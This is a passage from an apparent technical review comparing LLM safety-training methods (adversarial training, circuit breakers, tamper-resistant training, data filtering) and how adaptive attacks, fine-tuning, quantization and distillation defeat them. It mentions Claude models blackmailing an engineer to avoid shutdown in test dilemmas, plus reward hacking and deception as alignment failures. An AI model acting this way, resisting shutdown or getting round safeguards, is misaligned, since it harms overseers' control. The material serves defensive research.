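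The trade-off was better on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with little safety training. MixAT reduced the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 15%, and the model still answered 74% of harmless requests. Training on disturbed embeddings left the attack rate at 67.5%, and the model answered only half of the harmless requests. Each attack figure comes from 40 harmful requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 percentage points.

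The paraphrase baseline also relied on slightly more than a dataset, because it and the other methods all used a loss that makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. A developer could get a similar effect from preference pairs, but not from supervised fine-tuning.

Searching over disturbances is much cheaper than searching over text. On one H200 processor, latent adversarial training of Llama-3-8B took 1 hour 25 minutes and cost about $7, and MixAT took 1 hour 40 minutes and cost about $8. With GCG text in 10% of the training mix, a run took almost 13 hours and cost $64. The paraphrases added less than a dollar per run. A developer can therefore use disturbances to get much of the robustness to odd-looking token strings for far less than it costs to generate the strings.

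The search for attacks has to run during training. When the researchers instead generated every attack in advance against the original model, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%. Training on a file of pre-generated attacks would therefore lose much of the benefit, even if a pipeline could accept disturbances as data.

### Attacks designed for the defense

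The MixAT comparison used only existing attacks and did not adapt them to the defenses. Such tests have misled researchers before. Zou and colleagues reported that embedding attacks succeeded against circuit breakers 15.7% of the time on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) improved the attack without tuning it, and the rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. When Schwinn and Geisler also checked up to 20 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

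Embedding attacks require the model's weights, so they matter mainly for open models. The improved attack also succeeded every time against three ordinary chat models. Schwinn and Geisler treat embedding attacks as a sanity check, because an attacker with unlimited control over the embeddings should always succeed, so a low success rate suggests a weak attack. Their result did not establish whether circuit breakers withstand text-based attacks.

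Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, answered that question. They tested 12 defenses with attacks that they adapted to each one, using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradients and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Three of the 12 appear earlier in this account:

| Defense | What training changes | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
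| Circuit breakers | Activations | 100% on HarmBench |
| StruQ | Examples | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Examples (preference pairs) | 96% on AgentDojo, up from 2% with fixed attacks |

Changing the model's activations gave no more protection than changing its training examples. The figures don't show which of these defenses is stronger, because each faced a different test and all of them failed almost completely. The other nine defenses, which used special prompts, filters or hidden checks, did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

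Nasr and colleagues did not test latent adversarial training, MixAT, role marks or learned gates. They conclude from earlier research on image classifiers that adversarial training works only when the search for attacks runs inside the training loop, and even then only against the kinds of attack it searches over. This conclusion favors latent adversarial training and MixAT over fixed datasets, and it fits the finding that MixAT was less robust when its attacks were generated in advance. It explains the failure of circuit breakers less well. Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with methods that train on existing attacks, but the original recipe used plain harmful text rather than attacks.

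One comparison does favor deeper access. The learned attention gates described earlier used the same training data as Meta SecAlign, and their lead in blocking injections grew under adapted attacks, though models with the gates completed somewhat fewer tasks.

Given these results, developers should have their defenses tested by someone who knows how they work and tries to defeat them, using both human attackers and automated search. A low success rate against a published list of attacks mainly shows that the attacks are old. On a subset of the defenses, automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Testers also need to read the answers graded as successful, because an attack can fool the grading model.

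The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who can regenerate answers needs only one harmful one. On a MixAT-trained Llama-3-8B, sampling more randomly barely changed the average attack success rate, but it raised the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers with ample computing power could break each defense. They did not measure how much harder each defense made an attack. Two defenses that both eventually fail could still differ greatly in how many attackers they stop.

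### How much better data can achieve

Comparisons with data-only training depend on how good the data is. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* how much that quality can vary. They wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving as agents in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

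The obvious dataset was about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas. Training on these 30 million tokens reduced misbehavior only to 15%. The researchers then regenerated the answers with extra instructions to think about ethics and honesty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant's actions were equally good in both datasets, but the new answers explained the reasons for them. Misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

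A 3-million-token dataset of a different kind of conversation did equally well. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit. Training on the similar dilemmas improved the test scores but didn't make the model much better elsewhere.

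In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's trial of similar documents, described earlier, was much less encouraging, but it left out the safety training that Anthropic's models received afterward.

Kutasov and colleagues did not compare their datasets with any method that changes activations. Nobody in their tests adapted prompts to defeat the training, so their results concern good behavior in unfamiliar situations more than resistance to attackers. The results still matter for the comparison because, with the same loss and the same kind of dilemma, the wording of the answers made the difference between 15% and 3%. Researchers who compare a new loss with a mediocre dataset may therefore credit the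 loss with a gain that better examples would have produced.

### What automated researchers chose

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents search for the best methods. Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten alignment failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could change the data, the loss or the activations, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model. Each training run was limited to about 30 minutes on one processor.

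Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so raising a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as closing half the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks per failure with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception, 79% for prompt injection and 67% for jailbreaks, but only 26% for sycophancy. None reduced general ability enough to fail the study's checks, though these could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction following became somewhat worse for all ten failures.

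The winning methods included both data recipes and changes to the loss. The winner for deception was a data recipe that used the ordinary fine-tuning loss on some 2,000 to 2,600 examples, most of which paired a misleading prompt with the model's own honest answer. Some examples differed only in whether a statement planted in the prompt was true, to teach the model to correct false statements instead of contradicting everything. The best proposal from a human researcher for the same failure was also a form of consistency training with the ordinary loss.

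For sycophancy, the winning method changed the loss and used activations. It trained the model to match the token probabilities of a teacher, a second copy of the model whose activations the program had steered away from sycophancy.

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on preference optimization. Steering appeared in 24%, usually in addition to one of these. For power seeking, 95% of the proposals used preference optimization, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the activation direction that controls refusal. Most of the methods therefore relied mainly on data and standard losses, though the agents also used internals when seeking robustness to attack.

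Chen, Wen and Kirchner then repeated the sycophancy search on Qwen3.5-2B with some options forbidden. The last two columns of the table show the share of the gap that each search's best method closed on an easy benchmark about feedback on a user's work and a hard one about judging personal conflicts.

| What the agents could use | Combined score | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
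| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus matching a teacher's probabilities | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

About two-thirds of the difference between supervised fine-tuning and the unrestricted search comes from the step between the second and third rows. That step requires a new loss on the outputs but no access to activations. The remaining third comes mostly from steering. The program steered the teacher, so a developer would need access to the teacher's activations to produce the training targets, but would not need activations to update the model.

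The combined score makes training data look less effective than it is. The score is a geometric mean, so low results on the hard benchmark pulled the totals for supervised fine-tuning close to zero, even though fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap on the easy one. Each row also comes from a single search on one small model, and no search tested preference pairs on their own.

In a final experiment, the agent could write training examples but could not change the training method. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some supervised alignment training but little of the production training that followed. The agent's best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent had used that audit to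 choose among more than 50 attempts, so the score probably overstates the dataset's quality.

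## Do the effects survive later training, compression and merging?

Developers often change a model after its safety training. They may fine-tune it for a new product, run more reinforcement learning, store its weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization), delete weights that contribute little (pruning) or average its weights with those of another model (merging). A method such as circuit breakers applies its loss only during its own training, so these later steps do nothing to maintain the effect.

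A developer who controls the whole pipeline can put the safety step last or repeat it after each change. But once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ordinary users, who may remove a safeguard by accident, from attackers, who may remove it on purpose. A method that withstands accidents can still fail against an attacker, who can try many kinds of training and keep whichever works.

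### Quantization

Quantizing a model to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for a weight, and the program rounds each weight to the nearest one. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the spacing between neighboring values as

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the weights range from −1 to 1, the spacing at 4 bits is 0.125. Suppose that unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose some knowledge, moves a weight from 0.26 to 0.29. Both values round to 0.25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits the spacing is about 0.008, and the two values stay apart. When rounding erases most of the changes, the compressed model is almost the same as a compressed copy of the original, including the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove.

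*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first drew attention to the fact that quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge. In later tests on news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit quantization. As one remedy, the 2024 paper proposes unlearning with a large learning rate, so that the weight changes are big enough to survive rounding.

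The same arithmetic applies to any method that makes small changes to the weights, so quantization could also weaken circuit breakers or latent adversarial training. The figures for unlearning don't show how much weaker these methods would become. A developer who serves a quantized model should therefore run the safety tests on that version.

### Harmless training

Training on harmless data can weaken safety training too. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues showed this for distillation in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026). Their students were three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each learned from a larger model of the same family on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, with a loss that weighted the reference answers and the teacher's token probabilities equally. The researchers formatted the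 instructions either as plain text or with the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, but always tested the students in the chat format. The table gives attack success rates in percent on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another collection of harmful requests.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
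| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

The chat format did more damage than plain text, but the students also learned more from it, so a developer who switches to plain text loses some of that learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in the chat format did similar damage to Gemma on SORRY-Bench (53.2%) and to Qwen on HarmBench (31.9%), so the problem isn't specific to distillation. Developers can also use distillation deliberately to make unlearning last.

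Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format. Their follow-up test with Llama and Gemma supports this only weakly, because the large increases in attack success occurred only when teacher and student used the same format. When just one of them used the chat format, the increase was less than three points.

These students had only ordinary safety training, but circuit breakers have the same weakness. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons, then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned. Adding latent adversarial training to the circuit breakers did not prevent this.

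### Tamper-resistant training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards last by simulating later fine-tuning inside the training loop. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, for example, the developer first pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward random vectors. Each step of TAR then works as follows:

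1. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It can repeat this with several different attacks.
2. It calculates a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, and the gradient of that loss.
3. It applies this gradient to the model from before the attack, along with the gradient of a retain loss. The retain loss preserves the model's predictions on ordinary text and keeps its residual stream close to where it was before TAR.

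The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance and general ability. An exact gradient would have to pass back through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose an attack moves a weight from 1.00 to 0.70, where the tamper-resistance loss has a gradient of −2. With a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring the retain loss, the original weight changes from 1.00 to 1.02.

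To make hazardous knowledge resistant to tampering, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy in the attacked copy's predictions, so that it spread probability evenly over many tokens. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step. When they instead maximized the attacked copy's loss on hazardous text, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered.

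The researchers ran TAR on Llama-3-8B for 750 steps, then attacked the model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. RMU is the unlearning method also used as a baseline for selective gradient masking.

| Subject | Original model | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Other knowledge: original | Other knowledge: TAR |
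|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR looked far more durable than RMU here, but it lowered general knowledge by about 11 points. It helped much less with refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% for TAR (61.7% in the paper's text), 72.5% for the ordinary chat model and 84.8% for circuit breakers. Circuit breakers therefore left the model no safer than ordinary refusal training once someone fine-tuned it.

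### Representation noising

Circuit breakers redirect harmful activations at only a few layers, and the information needed for a harmful answer may survive in another form. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove that information. Their method, RepNoise, trains the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$$

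The terms $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$ are the ordinary prediction losses on harmless and harmful answers. Because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$ has a minus sign, training makes harmful answers less likely. The noise term measures how far the distribution of activations on harmful text is from Gaussian noise at each layer.

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the model's responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). At the highest of three learning rates, the original model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.73, while the model protected with RepNoise reached 0.12. Extra refusal training before the attack did not help, as that model scored 0.74. RepNoise barely changed the model's general ability, and the protected model could still learn harmless tasks.

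RepNoise protected the model only when the noise reached the early layers. When the researchers froze roughly the first ten layers while applying RepNoise, a fine-tuning attack with 1,000 examples overcame the protection and raised the score to 0.73. Training without the noise term mainly changed the last layers and failed against stronger attacks.

Harmless fine-tuning on five datasets did not by itself undo RepNoise. But after fine-tuning on one of them, an attack with 1,000 harmful examples raised the score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 when no harmless training came first. Rosati and colleagues also found that either higher learning rates or harmful questions from a different collection could defeat the method.

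### Sharpness-aware optimization

Latent adversarial training looks for the worst small change to the activations. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, looked for the worst small change to the weights, since a relearning attack changes the weights. They adapted sharpness-aware minimization, an existing technique that seeks weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. For unlearning, the objective is

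$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho}\; \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

where the forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it has kept the rest, and $\rho$ limits the change $\delta$.

The inner search needs no repeated steps, because a formula gives a good approximation. The forget loss rises fastest along its own gradient, so the worst change is

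$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

With two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and $\rho$ = 0.1, this gives a change of (0.06, 0.08). The program adds this change to the weights, calculates the gradient of the forget loss there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. To a first approximation, this is the same as minimizing $\ell_f + \rho\lVert\nabla \ell_f\rVert_2$. Training therefore favors weights around which the forget loss is flat, so a small change to the weights restores little of the knowledge.

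Without sharpness-aware unlearning, one pass of fine-tuning on 20 to 60 of the unlearned examples restored harmful answers in Zephyr-7B. Fan and colleagues report that the method consistently improved resistance to relearning, for hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text, and helped against jailbreaks. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends the idea to models that process images as well as text. Sharpness-aware unlearning might also help the effects survive quantization, since rounding also moves every weight by a limited amount.

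None of these methods can be implemented by changing the training data alone. TAR has to attack a copy of the current model, RepNoise needs a loss on the activations, and sharpness-aware optimization computes gradients at perturbed weights rather than the model's current ones.

### Repeating the attacks

Qi and colleagues retested the released RepNoise and TAR models and found both much less durable than the original results suggested. They used only fine-tuning attacks, the kind both methods were said to resist.

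**Random seeds.** The original RepNoise code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks meant to recover biosecurity knowledge. In the original results, accuracy after these attacks was between about 25% and 45%. When they ran each attack with five seeds, accuracy exceeded 60% at least once for every attack.

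**Training settings.** Training with a widely used Hugging Face program broke both defenses more reliably than training with the original researchers' code. TAR works partly by making the gradients very large at the start of an attack, which can ruin the model before it relearns anything. The attack succeeded consistently when the attacker avoided this by raising the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, then lowering it again.

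The first released TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning, so the model still had much of the knowledge.

They also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The table gives percentages for the original Llama-3-8B and the two released versions of TAR. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and HEx-PHI measures how often a model complies with harmful requests.

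| Test | Original model | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful answers | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

TAR's developers released version 2 after finding biology text in the data that was supposed to preserve the model's other abilities. This version no longer revealed its knowledge in the chat format, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The developers also narrowed their claim from resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, as quoted by Qi and colleagues, to resistance to hundreds. In the revised paper, they acknowledge that TAR is sensitive to low-rank adapters and some learning rates, and argue that training against such weaknesses can patch them.

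Qi and colleagues accept that these defenses may still make attacks harder, but they object to broad claims of durability based on a few attack settings.

### Training for longer

An attacker with the weights can also keep training the model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defenses to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. The six included sharpness-aware unlearning but not TAR or RepNoise. Across three learning rates, all 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, every protected version of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model.

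One defense kept harmfulness below 0.07 on Zephyr-7B, but the defended model scored 0.43 for general ability before the attack, compared with 0.66 for the unprotected model. In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful model that was also less capable. Each run used a single seed, but the direction of the effect was the same every time.

According to Zloczower and colleagues, the pattern arises because each defense prepares the model for a limited change, such as a small shift in the weights or a short simulated attack, and enough training moves the model beyond it. One of the six, SDD, trains the model on examples that answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. It eroded along with the methods that change the loss, so building the defense into the training data was not enough to make it last.

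### Deep Ignorance

Filtering the pretraining data leaves less for later training to restore, because the model never learns the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breakers on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords about dangerous biology. The strong version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens of training. The filters used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. As baselines, they added circuit breakers to the model trained on unfiltered data, with and without latent adversarial training.

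Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge about equally well. The main attack then fine-tuned each model on 24,453 documents about biological threats, in two passes totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The researchers ran this attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with low-rank adapters. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by post-training methods. The Wikipedia fine-tuning that undid circuit breakers had no effect on the filtered models.

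For this kind of knowledge, a data-only method clearly outlasted one that changes activations. But the data-only method was applied throughout pretraining, while the other briefly adjusted a finished model. Selective gradient masking, which needs deeper access but also acts during pretraining, resisted relearning about as well as strict filtering in the much smaller experiment by Shilov and colleagues. The timing of a method may therefore matter more than whether it uses data or internals. A developer with a finished model would have to train again from the start to use either filtering or masking.

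Circuit breakers still kept models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models used the passage to answer well, but models with circuit breakers did not, even if their training data had also been filtered. Combining the two methods also improved protection against prompts with worked examples and against attacks on the activations. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

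Another data-only method showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The researchers rewrote the threat documents with false information and mixed them into the last stage of training, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to teach the correct information than one that knew nothing about the subject. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions.

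The attack that filtering withstood was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two H200 processors. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They tested only models without instruction tuning, and only on factual questions.

Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content, and found that they were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered models. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can show a general tendency without any precise knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between whole scientific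 fields and simpler tendencies in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They add that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them require substantial resources.

### Pruning, merging and reinforcement learning

The experiments on TAR, RepNoise and Deep Ignorance did not include pruning or merging. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research in which pruning some neurons or parts of the weight matrices undid ordinary refusal training. They did not try pruning on RepNoise or TAR, because both were presented only as defenses against fine-tuning.

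Merging can weaken a safeguard by averaging weights. If safety training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, averaging the protected model with the unprotected original gives 0.55, which keeps half the change. The protection may not fall by the same proportion, so the developer has to test the merged model.

Reinforcement learning is a more important gap, because it makes up much of current post-training. Rosati and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and named harmful reinforcement learning as a critical topic for future work. The attacks on TAR and on the filtered models also used supervised fine-tuning. A developer who applies one of these methods before reinforcement learning can't assume from these results that the effect will survive.

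## Do results from small open models hold for the largest models?

Most experiments on deeper access used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and very few went beyond 32 billion. The models that large developers sell are probably much bigger. They also reason at length before answering and work as agents over many turns. Researchers may mean three different things when they say a method scales, and each needs separate evidence: it still runs on a larger model, it still works there with the same settings, or it still beats the data-only alternative.

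The table gives the largest model in the tests described so far. Other groups may have gone further.

| Method | Largest model | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Gemma-2-9B | Assogba and colleagues |
| Latent adversarial training | Gemma-2-9B | Assogba and colleagues |
| Activation consistency training | Gemini 2.5 Flash (size not public) | Irpan and colleagues |
| Preventative steering | 70 billion parameters | Riché and colleagues |
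| Concept ablation | 70 billion parameters | Riché and colleagues |
| VSPO | Qwen3-4B | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million parameters | Shilov, Cloud and colleagues |
| GRAM | 5 billion parameters | Roland and colleagues |
| GRAFT | Qwen3-32B (8B in reinforcement learning) | Ward and colleagues |
| Segment embeddings (ISE) | Llama 2 13B | Wu and colleagues |
| AIR | 8 billion parameters | Kariyappa and Suh |
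| ASIDE | GPT-OSS-20B, where it failed | Shilov, Yang and colleagues |
| Learned attention gates | Llama-3.3-70B | Shilov, Yang and colleagues |
| Probe as reward or loss term | GPT-OSS-20B | Ustaomeroglu and Qu |
| Penalty on relying on a concept | 32 billion parameters | Fel and colleagues |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | Rosati and colleagues |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | 8 billion parameters | Zloczower and colleagues |

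All the methods except ASIDE at least ran at these sizes. Steering a finished model is also possible with larger and compressed models. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) applied its method to a version of Llama-3.3-70B with 4-bit weights, and accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The model already scored between 78% and 99% on these tests before steering, so there was little room to show how well steering works at that size.

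### Settings rarely transfer

The right layer and strength for a method that changes activations depend on the model. If activations at the chosen layer have a typical length of 10 in a small model and 100 in a large one, a steering vector of length 5 is half as long as the small model's activations but only a twentieth as long as the large model's. Adding it at the same strength could therefore have no effect on the large model.

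Even models of similar size need different settings. Zou and colleagues doubled the weight on the circuit-breaker losses when they moved from Mistral-7B to Llama-3-8B. Their probe for harmful text used layer 16 in Mistral but the last layer in Llama-3. They also tried replacing their rerouting loss with the one from RMU, which pushes activations toward a fixed random vector. On Mistral, this lowered the average attack success rate to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for their own loss, but made conversation quality somewhat worse. On Llama-3, training with the RMU loss did not converge.

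RMU has a coefficient that sets the length of its random target vector. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B, while *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used 50 for Llama-3-8B. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) searched over layers and training lengths for Llama-3-8B and found that most combinations either left the model unaffected or seriously damaged its general ability.

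RMU has also failed on a larger model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to models with 3, 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. To see how much each method had changed a model, they calculated

$$\hat F_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

for every weight $\theta_i$ they examined. This is the average squared gradient over a set of texts $C$, and it is large if a small change in the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions on those texts. They then compared the values before and after unlearning.

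On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed these values by 7.05% for hazardous text, 6.04% for harmless text on related subjects and 0.24% for general text. On Zephyr-7B, it changed them at least as much for harmless text on related subjects as for hazardous text. On Qwen3-32B, every change was below 1.5%, so Ataee and Triantafillou classify RMU as having done essentially nothing. Stronger settings might have worked on Qwen3-32B, so this result is better evidence against reusing settings than against RMU.

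Larger models may also be harder to steer for reasons that tuning cannot fix. A concept that lies along one direction in a small model might spread over several in a large one, so a single vector would capture less of it. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in 16 combinations of steering method and dataset. It scored each model by the harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and diversity, which is low if any of the three is low. The smaller model did significantly better in eight combinations, the larger one did significantly better in two, and six were inconclusive. The comparison covers only two models from one family and doesn't establish why the larger one did worse. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also found that the effect of steering varied with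 model size, and suggested that the best technique may vary too.

Both studies steered models after training. A method that steers during training could behave differently, because the weights adapt to the steering vector. There is little evidence on how this varies with model size. In the audit of preventative steering on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the researchers did not search for the best layer in the largest model, so the audit's results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of settings.

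### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. In these models, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The router multiplies the token's activation $h$ by a matrix $R$ to score each expert, then selects those with the highest scores. Adding a steering vector can change $h$, and therefore which experts' weights the model uses.

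Suppose activations have three dimensions and there are two experts, whose scores are the first and second numbers in the activation. For the activation (2, 1, 0), the scores are 2 and 1, so the token goes to the first expert. Adding the steering vector (−2, 0, 3) gives (0, 1, 3), which sends the token to the second expert. That expert may be bad at this kind of text, and the researcher computed the vector while other experts were active.

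*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. On Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, four existing steering methods succeeded 9.5% of the time on average. Forcing the model to keep its original choice of experts raised the success rate to 51.8%. The paper's own method applies the projection used in concept ablation to the steering vector, removing the part that would change the router's scores (the part in the span of the rows of $R$). In the example, this turns (−2, 0, 3) into (0, 0, 3), and the scores stay at 2 and 1. The edit can still affect routers in later layers, so the method also runs the model once without steering and uses the result to correct those routers' inputs. Across six mixture-of-experts models, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6%.

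The problem may depend on how the vector is chosen and applied. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) steered three such models, including the same version of Mixtral, and found that routing did not interfere with steering.

Routers cause a different problem during training. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested RMU and three other unlearning methods on two mixture-of-experts models and two ordinary ones, with settings tuned for each. The mixture-of-experts models generally lost much more general ability. As training went on, their routers sent hazardous text to experts that had not handled it before. This reduced the training loss without removing the knowledge from the experts that held it, and it damaged unrelated experts. Freezing the routers did not help, because changes in earlier layers still altered their inputs.

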